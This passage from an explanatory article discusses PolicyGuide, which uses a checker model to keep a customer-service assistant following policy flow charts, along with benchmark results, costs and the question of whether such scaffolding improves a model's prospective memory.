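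Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, apply the idea to customer service. They had a model turn each company's policy into a flow chart of the steps for every kind of request. Before the assistant answers a customer, a second model finds the first step the assistant hasn't completed and gives it instructions for what to do next. If the assistant tries to change an account too early, the software blocks the change and runs the check again. It blocks only one attempt per customer message, so an immediate second attempt can succeed.

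Kang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. They counted a task as solved only if the assistant succeeded in all four attempts, since a company needs consistent results. PolicyGuide raised the average share of tasks solved from 42 to 62 percent. Most of the gain came from telecom, where fixing a fault requires many steps in order. The share solved there rose from 19 to 61 percent, while the share in retail barely changed.

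They also tested parts of the system separately. The retail and telecom figures here come from smaller sets of 40 tasks each.

| Setup | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 46% | 58% | 25% |
| Flow chart in the assistant's system prompt | 48% | 35% | 33% |
| Outside checker with the plain policy | 52% | 58% | 35% |
| Outside checker with the flow chart | 62% | 73% | 68% |

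Giving the assistant the flow chart to follow by itself made little difference in two of the industries and worsened its performance in the third. It didn't help in any of the industries on tasks that required a change to an account. The assistant had the procedure in its context throughout, so it didn't fail because it had lost the instructions. It did much better when something else kept track of its place in the procedure.

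The checks cost about 40 cents per conversation, and the checker makes its own mistakes. In an audit of 18 failures, Kang and colleagues attributed 10 to the checker handing the customer over to a human too early. A stronger assistant also gains less from the checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 72 percent of the airline tasks alone and 78 percent with PolicyGuide. It did just as well with a simpler guard that checked only attempts to change an account.

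That simpler guard wouldn't catch the spaniel, because the customer's remark doesn't lead the assistant to change anything. PolicyGuide checks after every customer message, but it tracks requests, and "my spaniel is coming too" may not look like one. The airline could solve this by having the checker determine, before the assistant confirms any booking, whether the customer has mentioned travelling with an animal. Software can detect a booking with certainty, and the check replaces a test of prospective memory with one of retrospective memory, on which models do much better. But the check won't run if the customer booked last week and is only choosing a seat today.

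### Whose memory improved?

These systems help models without improving their memory, much as a secretary's reminders make a manager more punctual. Zhao and Wu didn't retrain Gemma-E2B, so its memory was no better when it scored higher. The higher score shows that the model can do useful work when software keeps the list and asks narrow questions about it.

In OpenClaw, code recognises the trigger, so the same messages would still match if the developer replaced the language model. In PRO-MEMORY, the same model recognises triggers and acts on them, but it recognises them because the software prompts it to check specific intentions at every step. Similarly, a person who was repeatedly asked whether it was time to post a letter would no longer be doing a prospective memory task.

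For the same reason, these results can't show whether the reflexive-associative or the preparatory account better describes a language model. Software that checks each message against a list of rules monitors by design. Its success shows that monitoring can work, which neither side disputes, but not whether the model needed it.

An airline should know which component kept the rule, even if it only cares that the customer hears about registration. If it tests the complete system and later removes the store to save money, or moves the model to a product without one, the earlier results no longer apply.
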